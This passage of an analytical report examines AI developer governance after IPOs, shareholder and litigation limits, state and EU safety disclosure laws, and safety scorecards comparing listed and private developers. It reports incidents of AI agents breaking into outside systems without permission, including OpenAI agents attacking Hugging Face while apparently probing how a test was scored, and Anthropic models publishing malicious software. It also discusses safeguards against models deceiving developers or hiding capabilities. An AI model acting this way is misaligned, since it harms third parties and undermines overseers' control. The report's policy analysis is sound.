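| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half between them | Page and Brin, if they vote together |

The figure for Zuckerberg comes from Benzinga. Zuckerberg and Musk each choose the directors who are supposed to supervise them. Anthropic's founders have a smaller majority, must agree among themselves and cannot elect most of the board, so Amodei is easier to dismiss after a listing than either man. That difference comes from the Trust and has little to do with public shareholders.

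Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report each year on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information, and on what they were doing about it. Both boards opposed the proposal, which received about a sixth of the votes at each company. At Meta, where Zuckerberg alone could defeat any proposal, that was probably more than 40 per cent of the votes he did not control.

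Apple has no controlling founder, but a proposal there in the same year for a report on its use of AI also failed, with about 37 per cent of the vote. Most such proposals are only advisory, so a majority would not have forced the companies to publish anything. They have mainly made boards defend their record in public and shown how many other shareholders are dissatisfied. The proposals at Meta and Alphabet concerned misinformation, and an investor asking a company to delay a profitable model should expect less support.

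Making shareholder proposals has also become harder. In November 2025 SEC staff said that for the coming season they would stop ruling on most disputes over whether a company could leave a proposal off the ballot, which gave companies more freedom to exclude proposals. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares in the IPO must in any case hold them for a year before submitting a proposal. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated and has its headquarters, lets listed companies require shareholders to hold $1 million or 3 per cent of the voting shares to submit one.

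### Limits on lawsuits

If shareholders cannot outvote the founders, they depend more on the courts. On 17 September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer delay a company's IPO because its charter or bylaws required investors to take claims to arbitration. Arbitration is private and usually excludes class actions. SEC officials had previously discouraged such terms, and the private equity firm Carlyle dropped one from its planned listing in 2012 after they objected.

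The SEC reasoned that federal securities law does not override the federal law favoring arbitration. Supporters of arbitration say class actions mostly enrich lawyers and discourage companies from going public. But an investor who lost $33 on each of 100 shares has a claim for $3,300, which would not pay for one expert witness. Without class actions, section 11 would mainly protect large funds.

Arbitration would also keep safety evidence out of public view. The trial in *Musk v. OpenAI* put executives' messages and diaries on the record. An arbitrator might read the same documents and reach the same decision without the public learning what they contained.

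Anthropic probably could not require its shareholders to arbitrate their claims instead of going to court. It is a Delaware corporation, and a 2025 change to Delaware law requires a company that restricts where shareholders may sue to leave them at least one court in the state. A court might still hold that federal arbitration law overrides that requirement. Delaware law does not cover SpaceX, so its shareholders' access to a court depends on Texas law and the company's bylaws. Texas also lets a listed company require a shareholder to own up to 3 per cent of its shares before suing directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX, a 3 per cent stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

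No investor is publicly known to have sued SpaceX or Anthropic over a statement about AI safety since June 2026. Hardly any Anthropic investors would have had a reason to sue under section 11 yet. Rao's sales show that the shares were still trading above $90 on 27 November, so someone who had bought at $83 had lost nothing. Investors have up to three years from the offering to sue under section 11, and they normally do so after bad news has pushed the price down.

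### Does founder control protect safety decisions?

Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company accept a short-term loss for a long-term purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* presents founder control as protection from shareholder pressure. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, impatient funds could not vote in directors who would release it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* says the structure would also make a hostile takeover harder.

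The founders' votes let them ignore other investors, but they still have their own reasons to care about the share price. At the offering price, each of Anthropic's seven founders had a stake worth about $20 billion. Giving away 80 per cent would leave each with about $4 billion. Employees also own shares and can leave for a competitor if the price falls.

Critics object that the same votes would protect founders who decided to release a dangerous model. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports the company's warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter in which shares in technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors may have earned those returns because strong companies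 could demand such terms, and a rising share price does not show whether a product is safe.

Independent people appointed to protect a company's mission may also harm investors and defeat their own purpose, a danger some scholars call the "Ben & Jerry's risk" (Fortune, 2026). When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced an end to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in the territories.

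The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is useful, but Anthropic's Trust has one advantage. Ben & Jerry's board had authority over the social mission while Unilever controlled the business, so Unilever could work around the board. The Trust elects most of the directors who supervise Anthropic's whole business, and managers who ignored those directors could lose their jobs.

The public's lack of votes probably matters less for AI safety than critics suggest. Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet gave limited support even to a request for a report, and many would vote against a delay that cost them money. They might act after an accident cut the share price, but the harm would already have happened. At Anthropic, safety depends much more on whether the trustees choose directors willing to stop a release, and whether the founders and staff would let them. SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust,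 so if Musk insisted on releasing a dangerous model, no shareholder or director could remove him against his will.

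## Safety disclosure laws that apply whoever owns the company

Most people an AI model could harm own no shares in the company that made it, so securities law does little for them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to disclose some safety information for the public's benefit. These laws apply to private companies too, because coverage depends mainly on how much computing power a developer has used and how much it earns.

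### How the laws select companies

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the limit by training a model in stages. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

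The revenue test includes affiliates, meaning companies under common control. xAI therefore counts as a large developer because of SpaceX's revenue, and a group cannot avoid the test by putting its models in a subsidiary that earns nothing. Valuation does not count, so a start-up valued at $30 billion with no product to sell is not a large developer, even if its model is among the most capable in the world.

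New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York first defined large developers by computing power, then switched to revenue in 2026 to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Private status matters for one filing in New York and Illinois, where large developers must tell the state who owns them. A private developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50 per cent or more. The difference makes sense because SEC rules already require most people who acquire more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it. New York officials will learn the names of OpenAI's main owners from this filing, even though the company does not publish its share register.

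### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights from theft. It must also follow the framework and can face a penalty if it doesn't. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

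Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. The pledge was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic described as voluntary, and not in the separate framework it had already published to comply with the law. A developer can therefore keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that binds it. Even if the pledge had been in the binding framework, Anthropic could have dropped it, as long as it published the change and its reasons in time.

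When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Suppose the invented developer whose model gave testers usable help towards a biological weapon is a large one. If that test was part of an assessment under its framework, the developer could not lawfully omit the result from this report. It could remove details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it would generally have to explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

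SB 53 requires no public report on a model that only the developer's own staff use. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is a significant gap because a developer can use a model for months before selling it, including to help build the next generation of AI, which Amodei and others have warned about.

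Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow enough that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, whereas a listed company might have to tell investors about the same theft even if it hurt nobody. As far as is known, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so it would probably count only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's own controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

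Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the reports that does not name the developers.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban covers interviews and social media posts as well as formal reports, and it applies whether or not anyone has bought shares.

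The exception covers only statements that the developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable in the circumstances. If the invented chief executive said on a podcast that her model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, and honestly believed it because she had never asked to see the tests, California could argue that her statement was unreasonable. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor would have to show that she was at least reckless. The exception was a late concession. A California State Assembly analysis lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

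| | SB 53's ban | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The public | People who buy or sell securities |
| Which statements count | Those about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | Any material statement connected with a purchase or sale of securities |
| State of mind | No intent required, but a reasonable statement in good faith is exempt | Intent to deceive, or serious recklessness |
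| Who can enforce it | California's attorney general | Investors, the SEC and, for willful violations, the Justice Department |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Investors can claim their losses; SEC fines on a company can reach about $1.2 million per violation or its gain, if greater; up to 20 years in prison |

The ban applies more easily to facts than to forecasts. Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly was about AI in general, so it may not be a statement about Anthropic's own models. A promise to withhold a model until it is safe is about managing risk, and could mislead people if the speaker did not mean it. As with securities fraud, a later change of mind would not make the original promise false.

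Catastrophic risk has the same narrow meaning here as in the law's whistleblower terms. The incident must meet the minimum for casualties or property damage, and it must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A lie about whether a chatbot harms teenagers' mental health would normally fall outside the ban. SB 53 also gives shareholders no extra protection, because a fall in the developer's share price does not count as property damage.

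A $1 million fine is small for the most important AI developers. OpenAI loses that much about every ten minutes, at the rate of its latest reported quarterly operating loss. A long series of violations could cost more, but the law does not specify whether repeating one false sentence in 20 interviews counts as one violation or 20. The developer also pays the fine, so a chief executive faces less personal risk than under Rule 10b-5. The ban covers smaller frontier developers too, but the law sets no fine for them if they break it.

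### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains the same ban on misleading statements and the same exception. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state attorney general can seek it.

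New York's law requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, a phrase that California's law does not use. New York's financial regulator also has broad power to write further rules and could demand more than a general description, but it has not yet shown how far it will go.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It too bans misleading statements, and that ban appears to apply from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as Illinois's main addition to the earlier laws. Every year a large developer must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest, and it may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

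The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor's report to describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so the auditor may know more than the government.

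An audit of this kind would test whether the developer did what its framework promised, which outsiders now have to take on trust. It would not show that the model was safe, because a developer with weak safeguards could pass if it had promised only weak ones. The penalties match New York's (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever their developers are based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer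 with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

EU law carries heavier penalties but requires less public disclosure of test results. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, but the test results go into technical documents that the AI Office can demand. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, though they have considerable room to decide when that is. A developer can be punished under the Act for giving the regulator misleading information, but these duties contain no general ban on misleading the public.

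| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and changes to it; risk results at release, possibly redacted; yearly anonymous incident summary | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with the first yearly summary due in 2028 | The same, within a shorter deadline for incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same from 2028, plus a redacted audit report | The same |
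| EU, AI Act | Summary of training data; safety summaries from signatories of the code in some cases | Test results and technical documents; serious incident reports |

People outside California, New York and Illinois get much of the same information as residents, because developers post the documents these states require on their websites. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. The laws standardize disclosure more than safety, since each developer still chooses how much risk to accept in its framework.

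### Deceiving consumers

The Federal Trade Commission can act against any developer that makes deceptive statements to consumers. It has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and would matter to their decisions about a product, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, a private company, of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

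That case concerned exaggerated capability, like the SEC's cases against AI start-ups. A false claim about biological weapons is harder to fit into consumer law, because someone who wants help with emails may choose the same chatbot whether or not the claim is true. The FTC would have a stronger case against a developer that told parents its chatbot was safe for children when its own tests suggested otherwise. In September 2025 the agency ordered several companies that offer companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about possible harm, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026).

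On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. No charges from the investigation are publicly known. It included Anthropic before the company was listed, which shows that the FTC can investigate companies without public shareholders. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek an order against further deception and fine the company if it breaks that order.

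States have similar consumer laws, and some allow fines immediately. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and ignored safety warnings (Fortune (2026)). According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices and negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. With millions of users in the state, the total could far exceed a fine under SB 53, depending on how a court counts violations. The claims are unproven, but if Florida wins against Altman himself, leaders of private developers will have a stronger reason to check what they tell customers about safety.

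### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

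The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI had found, through tests and its internal experts, that the model lacked that ability.

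OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

If OpenAI's reading is right, it broke no promise. If the reading is wrong, OpenAI's good faith would not be a full defense, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. Good faith might still reduce the fine, and it could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing a clearer framework before the release, since the law lets developers lower their own standards if they do so openly.

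Only California's attorney general, not the Midas Project, can take OpenAI to court under SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating. No penalty under the law is publicly known. There is also no record of enforcement in New York or Illinois, where the main duties have not yet taken effect.

### Whether federal law will override the states

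SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the federal government would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one. Mondaq describes several grounds on which the government might challenge laws like New York's, including that they interfere with commerce between states or violate freedom of speech.

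The House proposal to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules is the more direct threat. No federal statute or court ruling is publicly known to have displaced any of the three. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. Federal rules with published audits could give the public more information than California's SB 53 does, but a ban on state regulation with no federal replacement would leave much of today's disclosure voluntary.

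Developers can also challenge disclosure laws in court. xAI asked a federal court to block a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 the judge refused a preliminary injunction, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality, according to Pao and colleagues. xAI appealed, and the judge has not made a final ruling on whether the law is valid. The same reasoning would help California defend SB 53 against a similar challenge, although courts might treat a summary of catastrophic risks as more controversial speech than a list of data sources.

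### Lipton's case for disclosure to the public

The law professor Ann Lipton argued for similar reporting duties before states began regulating frontier AI. In *Not Everything is About Investors* (2019), she points out that only securities law makes American companies publish a broad picture of their business. The reports are meant for investors, but regulators, employees, competitors and local communities have long relied on them too. When Congress and the SEC made it easier to raise money privately, these other readers also lost the reports, though nobody had considered whether they still needed them.

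Lipton also argues that investor-focused disclosure affects how companies behave. Investors get the information they need to press managers for profit, while customers and workers lack the information to resist when profit comes at their expense. People who want to know about a social harm have to present it as a financial risk. Lipton (2022), in *Corporate Reporting*, warns that this can distort what companies disclose and make it less useful to everyone except investors. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, treated sweeping regulation after an AI accident as a danger to the business.

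According to Lipton, reformers proposed general disclosure to the public in the early twentieth century and again in the 1970s. Each time, lawmakers settled for disclosure to investors, expecting investors to stand in for society. She proposes requiring all large companies to report, with size measured by assets, employees and revenue. The reports would cover topics including finances, governance, working conditions, political activity and customer safety.

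SB 53 follows Lipton's principle within a narrow field. A large private developer has to publish the results of its risk assessments because the public may need them, even if its investors do not. But Lipton's plan would also make OpenAI disclose its accounts and governance arrangements, which would help readers judge whether it could afford to delay a dangerous model. SB 53 does not even require a developer to disclose how much it spends on safety.

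Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, prefer to work through the SEC. They propose that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K and discuss each year how they manage AI risk. To include private developers, they would reverse the 2012 changes to the reporting threshold. Their plan could use the SEC's existing filing system and enforcement staff. Lipton's objection to disclosure designed for investors would still apply.

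### Cost, secrecy and leaders who say less

Cost is a serious objection to Lipton's full plan, which would cover many companies that have nothing to do with AI. It is a weak objection to SB 53, which requires smaller developers to provide only basic facts at release. California's lawmakers found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Illinois's audits will cost more, but they are affordable for a company that can raise $122 billion in one funding round.

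Security is a better reason for caution about disclosure, especially with biological tests. The state laws address this by allowing redactions and keeping incident reports confidential. But the developer makes the first decision about what to remove, and a reader who sees only a blacked-out passage and a sentence of explanation may not be able to tell whether the missing result was dangerous or embarrassing.

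The laws may also produce empty boilerplate. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires developers to do little more than adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. Developers even benefit to some extent from being vague, because one that promises "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to catch breaking its framework than one that names a test and a passing score. The dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project arose because OpenAI's framework was specific enough for an outsider to compare with what the company had done.

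Critics also worry that leaders will say less. Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm that advises technology companies, recommend plain, nontechnical language because courts are less likely to hold it to a precise definition. They cite a case against General Motors and its driverless car company, Cruise. In 2025 a federal judge let investors sue over the claim that Cruise's cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term with an industry definition, but not over the looser phrase "fully driverless".

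The same case shows why compulsory reports are useful. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, the company suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact. Cruise had to report the accident to regulators, and the judge compared that record with its public statements when he let the claims proceed. A release report under SB 53 could be used the same way if a developer's chief executive told investors that a model had passed a test it had failed.

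A leader who follows the lawyers' advice will therefore say less in interviews, but the developer must still publish its risk results when it releases a model. The public is more likely to lose company leaders' candid opinions than those results. No law requires Amodei to say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, and a cautious lawyer would probably prefer that he stop giving a number.

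## Whether private developers disclose less about safety than listed ones

Two scorecards of AI companies show no clear gap in safety disclosure between listed and private developers. They allow a rough comparison of Google and Meta, which are listed, with OpenAI, which is private, and with Anthropic while it was private.

### What the transparency index counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main general-purpose models. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it. A company gets a point for each disclosure that meets a published standard.

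Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers then scored every indicator separately, agreeing 89 per cent of the time and settling their disagreements by discussion. Companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

Ten of the indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the developer's safeguards, such as whether the developer published its risk test results when it released the model. The last column of the table counts these ten separately.

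| Company | Ownership in 2025 | Total out of 100 | Risks and safeguards, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Listed | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Private | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Private | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Private | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Listed | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Listed | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Private | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Private | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Listed | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Listed | 26 | 0 |
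| Mistral | Private | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Private | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Private | 14 | 0 |

The listed companies averaged 46 points and the private ones 37, but IBM accounts for the whole difference. Without it, the listed average falls to 34.

The two groups scored almost the same on the ten safety indicators, at 3.6 for listed companies and 3.4 for private ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 7, well ahead of Google and Meta. Only four companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, and three of them (AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI) were private.

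The index is useful for this question because it credits a company for disclosing information, whether or not that information is favorable. It does not check whether the disclosures are true. It also covers models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, before California's safety disclosure law took effect.

### What the safety index grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades how responsibly companies develop AI. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They also sent each company a 35-question survey.

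Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

This section uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, nine days before SpaceX's listing, so it counts xAI as private. It also counts Anthropic as private, although Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC two days before the cutoff.

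| Company | Ownership on 3 June 2026 | Overall score | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | Private | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Listed, through Alphabet | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | Listed | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Listed | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed, through Alibaba | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | Private | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | Private | 0.47 | D- |
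| Mistral | Private | 0.33 | D- |

Listed and private companies have almost identical average scores, at 1.27 and 1.28 respectively. Private developers took the top two places and the bottom three. In information sharing, the area closest to disclosure, private companies did slightly better, averaging about 1.7 against 1.5 for listed ones.

Some details also count against the claim that private developers disclose less about safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy. OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its staff's use of a model, even though the disclosure was unflattering, since the tests had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

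These grades have limitations. The institute has a position of its own, and one of its ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The overall score also combines what companies do with what they disclose, so a developer could publish everything and still get a poor grade for weak safeguards. The institute also generally had to assume that what companies told it was true.

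### Who answers when researchers ask

The best sign that listing affects disclosure is that listed companies responded more often to researchers' requests. Three of the four listed companies answered the institute's survey, compared with two of the five private ones. In the transparency index, four of the five listed companies wrote their own reports, compared with three of the eight private ones. Listed companies already have staff who prepare disclosures and check them with lawyers, so they may find such requests easier to handle.

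But the transparency team also approached companies that it never scored, and many of those that declined were listed, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Adobe and Baidu. The difference is much smaller when every company that Wan and colleagues name is counted, with four of ten listed companies and three of twelve private ones taking part. The share of approached companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

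### When agents reached outside systems

Both indices mostly measure documents that companies publish when nothing has gone wrong. An accident is a harder test of disclosure, because a developer may have to reveal something embarrassing. In several cases in 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got into other organizations' systems without permission.

| Developer and target | Ownership then | Event | Developer learned | Developer told victim or government | Public learned | Who revealed it |
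|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Private | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown | Attack: 16 July. OpenAI's role: by 18 August, exact date unknown | Hugging Face revealed the attack, OpenAI its own role |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | Private | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: three organizations | Private | April onwards | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
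| Meta | Listed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Listed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Hugging Face attack began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR, the independent evaluator that later worked inside Anthropic, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Those agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI took another four days to work out that its agents were probably responsible.

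OpenAI could not have disclosed its role during that first week because it did not know about it. A legal deadline for disclosure would not have helped, though better monitoring of the agents might have.

Anthropic's cases took longer to come out. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests that had been set up wrongly. One model had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computer systems. The earliest of these events happened in April, so the public learned of it three to four months later. We don't know when Anthropic found out, so we can't tell how long it knew before disclosing it.

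These dates don't show whether listed or private developers disclose incidents faster, because the dates of both incidents at listed companies are unknown. One was at Alibaba, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as "agentic behaviors without permission". The institute's reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly. The quickest known disclosure came from Hugging Face, a private company and the victim of the incident.

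An older case shows that a listed company can also fail to disclose a fault promptly, though being listed can make the delay expensive. In March 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. The public learned of it seven months later, from the Wall Street Journal. In the meantime its parent company, Alphabet, had told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let investors sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

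### Whether the SEC's incident rule would have forced earlier disclosure

After the Google+ case, the SEC adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days. The deadline runs from when the company decides an incident is material, which it must do "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but can leave out technical details that would hamper the response. The US attorney general can postpone the report if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

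The rule covers an unauthorized event that occurs on or through the company's information systems and jeopardizes "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them.

If OpenAI had been listed in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face through OpenAI's systems without authorization, the attack would probably have met the first part of the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident. The SEC has said that even an accident can count, so an outside hacker need not be involved.

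The second part is harder to satisfy. The main victim was Hugging Face, and damage to its computers would not count. OpenAI's lawyers could say that the company's own data and services were never in danger. The SEC could answer that the agents compromised the integrity of a system OpenAI owned by getting around the isolation of its test environment and exchanging messages there without approval. I think this argument is reasonable, but companies and courts are used to applying the rule to stolen data and disabled networks, so a cautious company could honestly conclude that it did not have to report.

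The incident would also have to be material to OpenAI's investors. It could well have been, since it exposed the company to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. If OpenAI had decided on 20 July, the day it discovered its role, that the incident was material, its report would have been due on 24 July.

Even on the reading least favorable to OpenAI, the rule would have led to an announcement eight days after Hugging Face's. The public would have learned from it who was responsible, perhaps earlier than OpenAI disclosed this. On the narrower reading, the rule would have required nothing.

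A listed OpenAI would also have had to publish a quarterly report by about mid-August, with updated risk factors if they had materially changed. After the Alphabet case, its lawyers would have been wary of describing runaway agents as something that "could" happen. The quarterly report would probably have been the more dependable source of pressure, though a slower one.

The rule looks even weaker for Anthropic's cases, because the harm fell mainly on three other organizations. If one of them had been listed, it might have had to report the break-in, but it might not have known whose model was responsible. An incident of the same size at Alphabet or Meta would be less likely to be material to the parent company. Duties to report safety incidents to state officials fit these cases better in principle, but their definitions are also narrow.

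### Other explanations for the differences

Who a company sells to seems to matter far more for disclosure than who owns it. Wan and colleagues class IBM, Amazon, AI21 Labs and Writer as focused on business customers. These four averaged 68 points, and the other nine companies averaged 29.

| Average transparency score | Listed | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on business customers | 67 (2 companies) | 69 (2 companies) |
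| Other | 33 (3 companies) | 27 (6 companies) |

Among developers that sell mainly to businesses, listed companies disclose no more about safety than private ones. A bank or hospital may ask for safety documents before it signs a contract, and once the developer has written them, publishing them takes little extra work. People who use a free chatbot don't have that bargaining power.

The priorities of a company's leaders matter too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that differences between companies depend mainly on how much each one prioritizes transparency. The history of the index supports this. Among the six companies scored every year since 2023, Meta fell from first place to last by 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. Meta stayed listed and OpenAI private throughout, so a change of ownership cannot explain either fall. Stricter indicators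 explain part of the drop in their scores, but those applied to the other four companies as well.

Founders' beliefs may also explain why private developers came both first and last in the safety index. Anthropic's founders have long talked about catastrophic risk, while the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently played it down. A founder who controls a private company can publish a great deal or almost nothing. Managers of a large listed company may have less freedom in both directions, which would fit the middling scores of Google, Amazon and Meta. Wan and colleagues suggest another reason for those scores, which is that the biggest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one.

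Company size is a weaker explanation. Small companies have fewer people to write reports, but Writer, a start-up, scored more than twice as much as Meta. xAI tied with Midjourney for last place despite having far more money.

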